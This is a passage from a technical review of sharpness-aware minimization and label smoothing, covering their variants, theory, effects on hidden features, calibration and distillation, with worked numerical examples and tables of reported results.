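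The newer variants add less accuracy than SAM itself does. XSAM reached 81.24% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, 0.3 points above SAM, and 77.22% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, 0.2 points above. LE-SAM's gains over SAM were larger, at 1.3 to 1.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 to 0.8 on ImageNet. Each of these results comes from the group that proposed the variant.

### Does flatness explain the gains?

The usual explanation is that flat minima generalise better. The training and test losses are slightly different functions of the weights, so their minima may be slightly apart. This displacement raises the test loss much less in a flat valley than in a sharp one. Results from SAM are consistent with this explanation. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found that LE-SAM had both the best accuracy and the lowest maximum curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of H.

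One mathematical objection comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), who showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that a network can become arbitrarily sharp without any change in its predictions. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron outputs v · max(0, ux). Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 gives the same output for every x. Suppose also that the only training point is x = 1, y = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. At u = v = 1 the loss is zero and the largest curvature is u² + v² = 2, so a perturbation of length 0.05 can raise the loss by about 0.0025. At u = 10 and v = 0.1 the largest curvature is about 100, and the same size of perturbation can raise the loss by about 0.125, even though both networks compute the same function and therefore generalise equally well.

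This shows that sharpness at a fixed radius cannot fully explain generalisation, though sharpness may still matter among the solutions that training finds. ASAM (adaptive SAM) instead lets each weight change in proportion to its size, and under its measure the two networks above are equally sharp. If scale were SAM's main flaw, ASAM should do clearly better. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, it gained 0.5 points over SAM on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 and nothing on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 (76.68% against 76.70%).

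The statistical evidence is mixed too. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) compared a large number of quantities that might predict generalisation, and measures based on sharpness were among the best. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) then tested scale-corrected sharpness on more recent networks, including transformers, and found that it did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalisation depending on the task. In several cases, sharper networks did better on test data from a different distribution than the training data.

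Two further results cast doubt on the idea that SAM works by lowering the worst loss nearby. If it did, a better search for that worst point ought to help, but when Chen and Zhou split the uphill move into several smaller steps, accuracy on CIFAR-100 went from 80.93% with one step to 80.91% with two and 80.65% with four. The second result comes from a variant called Friendly SAM. According to Wang and colleagues, its designers split the perturbation into a part that follows the gradient of the whole training set and a part due to the random choice of mini-batch, and found that the random part was the main source of the improvement. That part has little to do with how sharp the full training loss is.

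Chen and Zhou offer an explanation for the puzzling effect of extra uphill steps. After several steps the path has curved, so the gradient at its end, applied at the original weights, may no longer point towards the nearby weights with the highest loss. XSAM, which searches for that direction explicitly, reached 81.27% with one uphill step, 81.44% with two and 81.37% with four. These results give some support to the idea that avoiding high-loss neighbours helps, although the differences are only a few tenths of a point.

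LE-SAM's larger gains show that a varying perturbation radius can beat a fixed one, but they don't isolate curvature as the reason. Wang and colleagues take these gains as evidence that curvature matters rather than the gradient's length. They reason that scaling the perturbation to raise the loss by a fixed σ makes the gradient penalty constant. However, LE-SAM's gradient is approximately g + σHg/‖g‖², which is the gradient of L + σ ln ‖g‖. LE-SAM therefore still penalises the logarithm of the gradient's length, and this penalty has a stronger effect when the gradient is small. LE-SAM also reduces σ to zero over the final epochs, while SAM has no such schedule.

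SAM's accuracy gains are better established than the explanation for them. A user can rely on validation accuracy to tell whether SAM has helped, but not on measured flatness to choose between two trained networks.

### Fewer directions in the hidden layers

SAM's penalty involves the hidden features directly. For one training example, the gradient with respect to the last layer's weights has length

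‖p − y‖ · ‖h‖,

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y the target and h the activations of the last hidden layer. Training can shorten this gradient by making the prediction more accurate or by making the activations smaller. Label smoothing adds no such penalty on the size of h. SAM, however, leaves the target at 1, so nothing in its objective stops the network from becoming very confident.

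Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* that SAM reduces the rank of the features, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe a layer's activations over many inputs. They saw the reduction in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. In a simple two-layer network, they traced it to neurons that SAM switches off. Many neurons output zero whenever their total input is negative, so pressure towards smaller activations can switch some of them off entirely. The mechanism can be more complicated in deeper networks.

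A lower rank does not necessarily mean fewer features, because a network might keep all its features in fewer directions through superposition. The rank also doesn't show whether the remaining directions carry robust or non-robust features.

### Weak features first

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, worked out which features SAM learns first in a two-layer network where each input value xⱼ passes through one weight per layer. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, so the network's score is Σ wⱼ²xⱼ, where wⱼ is their shared value. The analysis covers training on a single example of class +1 whose input values, the feature strengths μⱼ, differ in size.

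Under ordinary gradient descent, each coefficient wⱼ² grows at a rate proportional to μⱼ, so the strongest feature always grows fastest. Under SAM the rate is

2μⱼ(1 − ρμⱼ/n),

where n is √2 times the length of the vector with entries μⱼwⱼ. (Both rates use a rescaled time, which doesn't affect comparisons between features at the same moment.)

Suppose the strengths are 1 and 2, ρ is 0.1 and all weights start at 0.07. Then n is 0.22. Under ordinary gradient descent, the weak feature grows at a rate of 2 and the strong one at 4. Under SAM, the rates are 1.10 and 0.39, because the uphill move lowers the weak feature's weights from 0.07 to 0.038 and the strong feature's to 0.007. In a two-layer network, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the weight paired with it in the other layer, so the strong feature has almost no gradient after the move. As the weights grow, a fixed ρ matters less,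 and once n passes 0.3 the strong feature grows faster.

If training continues until the loss vanishes and the relative sizes of the coefficients settle, SAM ends up favouring the same features as gradient descent. Before then, networks trained with the two methods rely on different features, which matters because real training always stops at a finite time. Moon and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits. Heat maps of the influential pixels showed that networks trained with SAM relied relatively more on faint and background areas than those trained with gradient descent.

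The effect disappears with only one layer. Moon and colleagues prove that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, SAM and gradient descent end up with weights in the same direction, whatever the value of ρ.

### One robust feature against a hundred weak ones

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) propose in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features. This would explain why they measured higher robust accuracy with SAM than with SGD under very small perturbations. Their intuition comes from a single layer that computes Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx, so a network that tolerates one kind of change may also tolerate the other. The analogy is loose, because SAM applies one weight change to a whole mini-batch, while an attacker can choose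 a different δ for every input.

They support the intuition with a linear model like the earlier example with 400 weak input values. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One robust feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of n non-robust features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small and does not denote the learning rate here. The classifier gives weight w to the robust feature and weight 1 to each of the others, and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. They study the relative weight w/n. The loss is the share of wrong predictions, not cross-entropy.

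#### Standard training

Take p = 0.95, n = 100 and η = 0.1, and consider an example of class +1. The non-robust features add up to a number S with mean ηn = 10 and standard deviation √n = 10. If the robust feature is right, the prediction is correct when S exceeds −w. If the robust feature is wrong, S has to exceed w. Raising w slightly rescues examples with S just below −w in the first situation and loses examples with S just above w in the second. At the best w these balance:

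p · (density of S at −w) = (1 − p) · (density of S at w).

For this normal distribution, the density at w is e^(2ηw) times the density at −w. So p/(1 − p) = e^(2ηw), and

w = ln[p/(1 − p)]/(2η) = ln 19/0.2 = 14.72.

The relative weight is 0.147.

#### Adversarial training

An adversary who can move each feature by ε shifts the mean of every non-robust feature from η to η − ε. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robust feature is unaffected. At ε = 0.05, replacing η with η − ε in the same calculation gives w = ln 19/(2 × 0.05) = 29.44, a relative weight of 0.294. Adversarial training at this radius doubles the reliance on the robust feature.

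#### SAM

Zhang and colleagues let SAM perturb only w, by up to ε in either direction, so it selects the w with the highest worst-case accuracy over that range. At this w, accuracy is equal at w − ε and w + ε, since otherwise moving w towards the more accurate side would raise the worst-case accuracy. Accuracy falls slightly more slowly above its peak at w = 14.72 than below it, so SAM selects a w slightly above the peak. SAM therefore gives the robust feature more weight than standard training does, as Zhang and colleagues prove.

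The increase is tiny, however. Expanding the accuracy around its peak gives a relative increase of about ε²/(3n). At ε = 0.3 this is 0.03%, which raises the relative weight from 0.1472 to 0.1473. The paper states a much larger increase, 2ε²/3, which would give 0.156, but its proof drops a factor of 1/(2n) from an exponent. A relative weight of 0.156 is impossible because the peak at 14.72 has to lie between w − 0.3 and w + 0.3, so w cannot exceed 15.02 and the relative weight cannot exceed 0.150. The same mistake affects the paper's formula for the SAM radius that matches a given adversarial radius.

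The next table gives each classifier's accuracy, calculated from the model. The last column gives the accuracy when an adversary shifts every non-robust feature by 0.05 against the label.

| Training | Relative weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1472 | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| SAM, radius 0.3 | 0.1473 | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Adversarial, radius 0.05 | 0.2944 | 95.1% | 95.0% |

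In this model, SAM improves accuracy under the shift by about 0.002 percentage points. The model matches the direction of the gains that Zhang and colleagues measured in real networks, but it cannot explain their size.

The rescaling problem also affects SAM, because the size of its effect depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. Dividing all the weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes a radius of 0.3 ten times larger relative to w, so the increase grows from 0.03% to about 3%.

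Because this model is linear, it cannot show what SAM does to learned features. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not carry over directly to networks with several layers, though they believe the insight does. The analysis by Moon and colleagues gives a reason for caution, because SAM temporarily favours the weak features in their two-layer network but slightly favours the one strong feature in the linear model.

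### Choosing ρ

Zhang and colleagues trained a small ResNet with several values of ρ, three times each. The figures are clean test accuracy in per cent, and ρ = 0 is ordinary SGD.

| ρ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.5 | 76.5 |
| 0.1 | 95.4 | 77.7 |
| 0.2 | 95.5 | 78.8 |
| 0.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| 0.4 | 94.7 | 78.7 |
| 0.5 | 94.5 | 77.8 |

Values from 0.1 to 0.3 work about equally well on CIFAR-10, but the gain disappears at 0.5. The range is wider on CIFAR-100. Other tasks may need smaller values. Zhang and colleagues searched only from 0.01 to 0.05 for labelling every pixel of an image. They used 0.05 to fine-tune a language model on film reviews, where clean accuracy hardly changed (84.6% against 84.4%). A sensible first search would try 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and keep the value with the best validation accuracy.

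The best value of ρ may not transfer to another network. A radius of 0.05 changes the weight vector by 0.5% of its length if that length is 10, and by 0.05% if it is 100. Anyone who changes the architecture or the weight decay should therefore tune ρ again. ASAM reduces this dependence, but it measures the radius on a different scale, so a value tuned for SAM cannot be reused directly.

Logging the loss at both the original and the perturbed weights helps, because the difference between the two losses directly measures how strong the perturbation is. In the two-weight example, the difference was 0.03, on a loss of 0.0845. If the difference is negligible and accuracy matches that of SGD, ρ is too small to have an effect. The hard-label loss has to be computed at the original weights.

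If ρ is too large, the hard-label loss levels off at a high value and validation accuracy falls. In an extreme case from the network of Moon and colleagues, with ρ = 0.1 and feature strengths of 1 and 2, initial weights below about 0.032 make both growth rates negative from the start. The coefficients shrink to zero, and the loss stays at ln 2 (0.69), the value for random guessing between two classes. Starting with a smaller ρ or larger weights avoids this collapse.

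Training can start slowly and still succeed. In the same network, with somewhat larger initial weights, the loss stays almost flat while the weak features grow, then drops quickly once the strong features take over. Someone who compared radii during the flat stretch could reject one that would have worked.

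## Label smoothing and what it does to the hidden layers

SAM's objective contains, at least approximately, a penalty on the size of the hidden activations. Label smoothing's objective changes only the targets and depends on the network only through its logits, but in the trained networks that researchers have measured, label smoothing also changes the hidden features.

### The loss in terms of logits

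Label smoothing with strength α over K classes sets the target to 1 − α + α/K for the right class and α/K for every other class. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) instead divides α among the wrong classes only, so with ten classes and α = 0.1 its targets are 0.90 and 0.011 rather than 0.91 and 0.01.

For logits z and any target t whose entries add up to 1, the cross-entropy is

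−Σ tₖzₖ + ln Σ e^(zₖ).

The second term does not involve the target. The first is −z_y for a one-hot target, where z_y is the logit of the right class. For a smoothed target it is −(1 − α)z_y − αz̄, where z̄ is the mean of all the logits. The smoothed loss is therefore

hard-label loss + α(z_y − z̄).

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) derive this form in *MaxSup*, a paper that proposes a modified version of label smoothing.

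Suppose there are ten classes, α is 0.1, and the correct class's logit exceeds each of the others by the same gap. With a gap of 8, the hard-label loss is 0.003 and the penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 × 8 = 0.72, for a total of 0.723. With a gap of 4.5, the hard-label loss is 0.094 and the penalty is 0.406, for a total of 0.500. This is the lowest possible total, because the predicted probabilities equal the targets. Ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows.

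| Classes | α | Right-class target | Lowest reported loss | Hard-label loss there | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.500 | 0.094 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.677 | 0.598 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.901 | 0.778 | 0.104 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.9001 | 1.015 | 0.105 | 9.1 |

With label smoothing, the training loss cannot fall below the entropy of the smoothed target. If an ordinary run with ten classes ends at a loss of 0.01 and a smoothed run ends at 0.52, the entropy accounts for 0.50 of the difference. Only 0.02 of the smoothed network's loss comes from missing its target, and its loss on the original labels is probably close to 0.09. With a thousand classes, the reported loss is about twice as high, but the network fits the original labels nearly as well.

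### The confidence penalty

*Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (Pereyra, Tucker et al., 2017) compared label smoothing with a confidence penalty, which discourages confidence more directly. The penalty subtracts βH(p) from the ordinary loss, where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities p and β sets the strength. RCAD also encourages high entropy, but at distant inputs rather than at the training inputs.

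Apart from constants and weighting, label smoothing and the confidence penalty both add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to the cross-entropy. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on their order. Label smoothing adds KL(u‖p) and the confidence penalty adds KL(p‖u), where p is the model's predicted distribution and u gives every class the same probability.

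The order of the arguments in the KL divergence affects how strongly each method regularises. Label smoothing uses KL(u‖p), which grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, while the confidence penalty uses KL(p‖u), which never exceeds ln K, or 2.30 for ten classes. The same coefficient therefore has a much weaker effect in the confidence penalty. With ten classes and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a logit gap of about 10, where the right class has a probability of 0.9996. Label smoothing with α = 0.1 produces a gap of 4.5, and the confidence penalty needs a β of about 0.24 to match it.

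Neither method won everywhere. All the networks in this table also used dropout, and lower figures are better.

| Task | Neither | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 without augmentation, error in per cent | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Predicting the next word, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| Recognising speech sounds, error in per cent | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |

The gains overlap with those of other regularisers. In machine translation, label smoothing raised BLEU, which measures similarity to human translations, from 21.24 to 22.42 without dropout but only from 23.41 to 23.52 with it. On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, Pereyra and colleagues found no benefit from the confidence penalty or other regularisers, including dropout.

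### Two readings of the claim

Label smoothing changes only the targets in the training objective, because the hidden layers enter the objective only through the logits. Pereyra and colleagues see this as an advantage, since the strength of an output regulariser doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. That dependence is a problem for weight penalties and for SAM.

As a statement about the trained network, the claim fails as soon as training starts, because the changed targets alter the gradient in every layer. For a hidden layer's activations, the gradient is

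Jᵀ(p − t),

where t is the target and the matrix J describes how the logits respond to those activations. *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* writes out this step for both losses. If the right class already has a probability of 0.999 and the other nine share the rest equally, smoothing at α = 0.1 makes this gradient 89 times as long and reverses its direction.

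The smoothed target also fixes part of the last hidden layer's activations. At the lowest possible loss, every training example has a logit gap of 4.5 between the correct class and each of the nine wrong classes. Because the logits are linear in the activations, this gives nine linear equations. In a layer of 512 neurons, with the output weights held fixed, these equations make all examples of a class agree along the nine directions that affect the classifier's output. The loss does not constrain the other 503 directions, so evidence that features change along them is more informative than evidence from the nine.

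### Tighter clusters

In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) visualised the change by projecting the last hidden layer's activations onto the plane through the output weight vectors of three chosen classes. They did this for three convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with α set to 0 or 0.1.

Each class formed a broad cluster without smoothing, whereas smoothing made the clusters much tighter and placed them at the corners of a regular triangle. Another plot showed toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench (a fish) from ImageNet. Without smoothing, the activations varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so one could measure how tench-like a given poodle was. With smoothing, the poodles lay on an arc at an equal distance from the tench, which erased almost all of that information.

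Accuracy hardly changed. It went from 86.8% to 86.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.1% to 72.7% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 80.9% on ImageNet.

The plots are limited, though, because they show only a plane within the directions that the classifier uses, where minimising the loss requires tight, equally spaced clusters. They confirm that training gets close to this arrangement but reveal little about the rest of the layer.

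### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears in the last hidden layer when training continues long after the training error reaches zero. It has three parts:

- the activations of all examples of a class converge to the class mean
- the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and point as far apart as possible, which for ten classes means an angle of about 96° between any two
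- each class's output weights line up with its mean.

*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* tracked all three parts over 800 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small photographs, with a smoothing strength of 0.05 and no data augmentation. Under label smoothing, the first two parts developed faster and went further. At equal within-class spread, the smoothed network also had more regularly arranged class means. This is because the label-smoothing loss is lowest only when all wrong classes have the same logit, which ordinary cross-entropy doesn't require.

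The paper's measure of within-class spread has the same limitation as the cluster plots. It includes spread only along directions in which the class means differ, and with ten classes there are at most nine such independent directions.

Class means and output weights were equally closely aligned under both losses, and the alignment stayed about the same regardless of smoothing strength. This is the clearest measured evidence for the claim, although it concerns the match between two layers more than the content of the features.

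The theory in the paper offers further support. It treats the last layer's activations as free variables, adds weight penalties, and solves for the best possible solution. Both losses lead to full collapse with the same arrangement of class means, and only the size of the activations and weights differs. The logit gap at the optimum is

ln(K/(α + s) − K + 1),

where s grows with the weight penalties. Since α and s appear only as a sum, weight decay with s = 0.1 and no smoothing gives the same gap of 4.5 as α = 0.1 and no decay. In this idealised model, label smoothing does nothing to the final features that stronger weight decay could not do. The paper also proves that the loss around the optimum is better conditioned with smoothing, meaning that its steepest and flattest directions differ less in curvature, which helps explain the faster convergence.

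Real networks stop short of the optimum, and their activations cannot each be set freely. The measured differences, at least in how the classes are arranged, may therefore reflect how far training has progressed towards a common end point.

### Information that disappears from the whole layer

Stronger evidence against the claim comes from experiments that try to predict something other than the class from the entire last hidden layer. In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Kudo (2025) trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs partly covered by a random handwritten digit unrelated to the label. Kudo then trained a second model to recognise the digit from the first network's last hidden layer. In an experiment repeated five times, label smoothing removed much of the information about the digit without significantly changing accuracy on the photographs.

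To test whether features carry over to another task, Zhou, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy was 81.4% with features from ordinary training and 74.6% with label smoothing. Label smoothing clearly changed the features, though part of the drop may arise because the information is still present but harder for a linear classifier to use.

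The information bottleneck is the idea that a good representation keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the input. Kudo proves that label smoothing achieves the best possible trade-off between the two on the training data, if the network is flexible enough and no input has two different labels. The proof uses as its representation a class drawn at random from the network's predicted probabilities. With ten equally common classes, this class carries ln 10 = 2.30 units of information about the label if the network fits the unsmoothed labels perfectly. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, it carries 2.30 − 0.50 = 1.80 units.

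The theorem is about outputs, so it does not explain the digit experiment. A perfectly fitted ordinary network already has outputs that depend only on the label. Kudo acknowledges that a network could compress its output and still keep redundant information in its hidden layers. The loss of digit information must therefore come from the way training proceeds.

### A preference for features that vary little

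Kudo also cites Chidambaram and Ge (2024), who found that label smoothing makes networks learn low-variance features, whose values differ little between examples of the same class. A small calculation shows why the loss favours these features.

Suppose a linear two-class model can use two features. Feature A is always 1 in the direction of the label, and feature B is either 0.5 or 1.5 in that direction, equally often. Either feature alone is enough to classify every example correctly. With label smoothing at α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the two logits differ by 2.94 on every example. A model that uses only A can achieve this, for a loss of 0.199. If the model gives both features a weight of 1.47, the difference is 2.21 on half the examples and 3.68 on the rest, and the loss rises to 0.212. Label smoothing therefore gives B no weight. Ordinary training keeps pushing the logits further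 apart, and the weight on B approaches half the weight on A.

In linear least squares, label smoothing only multiplies the solution by a constant, but with cross-entropy it changes the relative weights even in a linear model, which has no hidden layer.

Whether the preference helps depends on which features are stable. In another of Kudo's experiments, each image contained a whole handwritten digit surrounded by twelve randomly cropped pieces of it. Heat maps suggested that the ordinary network relied on the pieces, while the smoothed network relied only on the whole digit. This fits the calculation, because the pieces vary from image to image. But if feature A were a watermark that appeared on every training image of one class, label smoothing would make the model rely entirely on the watermark.

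### MaxSup

Zhou, Li and colleagues trace the loss of within-class variation to misclassified training examples. The penalty α(z_y − z̄) always pushes the right class's logit down, even when the network has put a wrong class on top. They call this error amplification. Their remedy, MaxSup, replaces the penalty with

α(z_max − z̄),

where z_max is the highest logit. When the prediction is correct, the two penalties are the same.

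"Error amplification" is too strong a name for the effect. Suppose a picture shows a cat, but the model gives logits of 1 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for rabbit. An ordinary update raises the cat logit in proportion to 0.886 and lowers the dog logit in proportion to 0.844. These figures become 0.819 and 0.810 with label smoothing at α = 0.1, and 0.919 and 0.910 with MaxSup. Label smoothing weakens the correction by less than a tenth and does not reverse it.

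An ablation on ImageNet with DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, gave similar results. Accuracy was 74.21% with ordinary training and 75.91% with label smoothing. Keeping only the part of the penalty that involves logits below that of the correct class gave 75.98%, and MaxSup gave 76.12%. The remaining, harmful part alone lowered accuracy to 73.63%, but removing it from label smoothing gained 0.07 points, less than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.16). Across repeated runs, MaxSup beat label smoothing by 0.4 points on this network and by 0.8 on a ResNet-50.

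The next table compares ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Within-class variation measures how much the features of images in the same class differ. The logit penalty is a regulariser that shrinks all the logits. The last column gives the percentage accuracy of a linear classifier on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Variation, training images | Variation, validation images | Transfer to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
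| Ordinary | 0.311 | 0.331 | 81.4 |
| Label smoothing | 0.263 | 0.254 | 74.6 |
| MaxSup | 0.293 | 0.300 | 81.0 |
| Logit penalty | 0.284 | 0.314 | 72.4 |

MaxSup restores nearly all the lost transfer accuracy. Within-class variation alone does not explain this, because the logit penalty preserves more variation than MaxSup on validation images but has the worst transfer accuracy.

Label smoothing may do less harm when the new task retrains the whole network. Zhou, Li and colleagues pretrained DeiT-Small on ImageNet and then fine-tuned it to label every pixel of an image. The score was 42.1 after ordinary pretraining, 42.4 after label smoothing and 42.8 after MaxSup.

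### Distillation

In knowledge distillation, a small student network learns from the predicted probabilities of a larger teacher. The probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong classes show which classes resemble each other, and label smoothing pushes the teacher to make these probabilities equal.

Müller and colleagues first noticed on handwritten digits that label smoothing can improve a teacher but make its student worse. A teacher trained with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. With label smoothing instead of dropout, the teacher's error was 0.59% and the student's was 0.91%. On CIFAR-10, students of teachers trained with label smoothing did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels.

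They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits gives about which of 600 training images was the input. The maximum is ln 600, or 6.4. For the smoothed network, the estimate fell late in training to slightly above ln 2, or 0.69, which is just enough to tell the two classes apart. The estimate assumes a normal distribution and uses only one logit difference, so its trend matters more than its exact value.

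Later results are mixed. In *Training Deep Neural Networks with Virtual Smoothing Classes*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) used their most accurate smoothed networks as teachers. The figures are student accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Teacher's α | No teacher | Ordinary teacher | Smoothed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.3 | 95.94 | 96.27 | 96.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 94.54 | 94.87 | 94.61 |
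| CIFAR-100 | 0.4 | 75.39 | 76.47 | 77.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.9 | 64.10 | 65.32 | 54.17 |

The failure on Tiny ImageNet may be due to the high temperature. Distillation usually divides the teacher's logits by this number, here 30, to make small differences between classes more visible. With 200 classes and α = 0.9, the teacher's ideal logit gap is 3.1. Dividing it by 30 gives the right class a probability of 0.0055 and every other class 0.0050, which leaves the student very little to learn from. This fits a finding by Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2022), cited by Zhou, Li and colleagues, that smoothed teachers can help considerably at a low temperature.

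### Accuracy

Zhou, Wei and colleagues searched a wide range of smoothing strengths for each network and dataset. The accuracies are in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | Smoothed | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 94.56 | 94.99 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.43 | 77.56 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNeXt-29 | 76.54 | 78.18 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 70.63 | 70.69 | 0.05 |
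| ImageNet | ResNeXt-50 | 77.57 | 78.31 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet | T2T-ViT-24 | 78.68 | 79.45 | 0.7 |

They conclude that a network with plenty of capacity for its dataset benefits from a larger α. ResNet-18, which is small for ImageNet, gained almost nothing. The table gives the best test accuracy among many values of α. They appear to have chosen α by test accuracy, which would make the reported gains somewhat too high.

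Test loss is a poor guide to whether label smoothing has worked. In a translation experiment that Müller and colleagues discuss, label smoothing raised BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8 but also raised perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92, which is an increase of about 0.05 in test loss. They found the same conflict in their own translation networks, and rescaling the logits did not remove it.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size.

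Temperature scaling is a competing method that needs no retraining. It divides all the logits of a trained network by one number, chosen on held-out data. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

| Data and network | α | Ordinary | Smoothed | Ordinary with temperature scaling | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 0.05 | 15.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | Müller and colleagues |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 | Müller and colleagues |
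| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.05 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.4 | *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 1.3 | *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-29 | 0.05 | 3.1 | 5.6 | – | Zhou, Wei and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt-29 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 34.7 | – | Zhou, Wei and colleagues |

Label smoothing improves calibration when it removes overconfidence, but worsens it when it pushes confidence too far below accuracy. On STL-10 the ordinary network was overconfident, but the smoothed one was so underconfident that dividing its logits by 0.6, which enlarges them, gave the best calibration. In the worst case, α = 0.4 with ten classes, the target trains the network to be 64% confident, but it is right about 95% of the time, and this 31-point difference is close to the measured calibration error. The α that gives the best accuracy can therefore ruin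 calibration. Zhou, Wei and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving the probability α to extra, made-up classes during training and ignoring them afterwards.

Temperature scaling can raise confidence as well as lower it, so it can correct much of the miscalibration. In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, however, the smoothed networks were still less well calibrated than the ordinary ones on all three datasets after both had been rescaled. The paper attributes this to the tight clusters, because misclassified test images also end up close to the mean of the wrong class, which makes the network confident about them.

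### Selective classification

In selective classification, a system answers only when it is confident and passes the remaining cases to a person. This requires correct predictions to have higher confidence than mistakes, which calibration does not guarantee. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish correct predictions from mistakes.

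Xia and colleagues (2024) found that label smoothing makes selective classification worse, as Kudo notes. The logit form may explain why. The penalty lowers the top logit on correctly classified examples, but on misclassified examples it lowers the right class's logit and leaves the wrong top logit alone. Only correct predictions lose confidence, so they become harder to tell apart from mistakes. Applying a single temperature to all predictions does little to separate them again.

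### Fine-tuned language models

Language models often become overconfident when fine-tuned to follow instructions. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned three models on three instruction datasets, each with α = 0 and α = 0.1. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, without and then with label smoothing.

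| Fine-tuning data | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 13.4 → 9.4 | 11.3 → 7.3 | 34.3 → 12.5 |
| Tulu3Mixture | 9.6 → 2.8 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 34.1 → 2.0 |
| OpenHermes | 7.1 → 1.4 | 3.8 → 1.6 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Calibration also improved on two other tests, and accuracy never changed by more than about one point. On one of those tests, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B have the same six figures after training on Alpaca, which looks like a copying error and needs checking.

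The benefit was smaller for LLaMA3 models with 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how confident these models can become. To be confident, a model with a large vocabulary has to push the right token's logit far above a great many others, and a small hidden layer limits how far apart the logits can be. Label smoothing therefore has less overconfidence to correct. Gemma2-2B fits this explanation poorly, because it improved most despite having a small hidden layer and the largest vocabulary. Huang and colleagues point to its cap on the size of the logits, but a cap should make overconfidence harder.

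Label smoothing can also use a lot of memory. The mean logit z̄ is taken over every token in the vocabulary, and the most memory-efficient implementations of cross-entropy do not compute it. For 8,192 tokens and a vocabulary of 256,000, a standard implementation needed 28 gigabytes to compute the smoothed loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a program that did this with 1.2 gigabytes and in less time.

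### Choosing α and when to avoid the method

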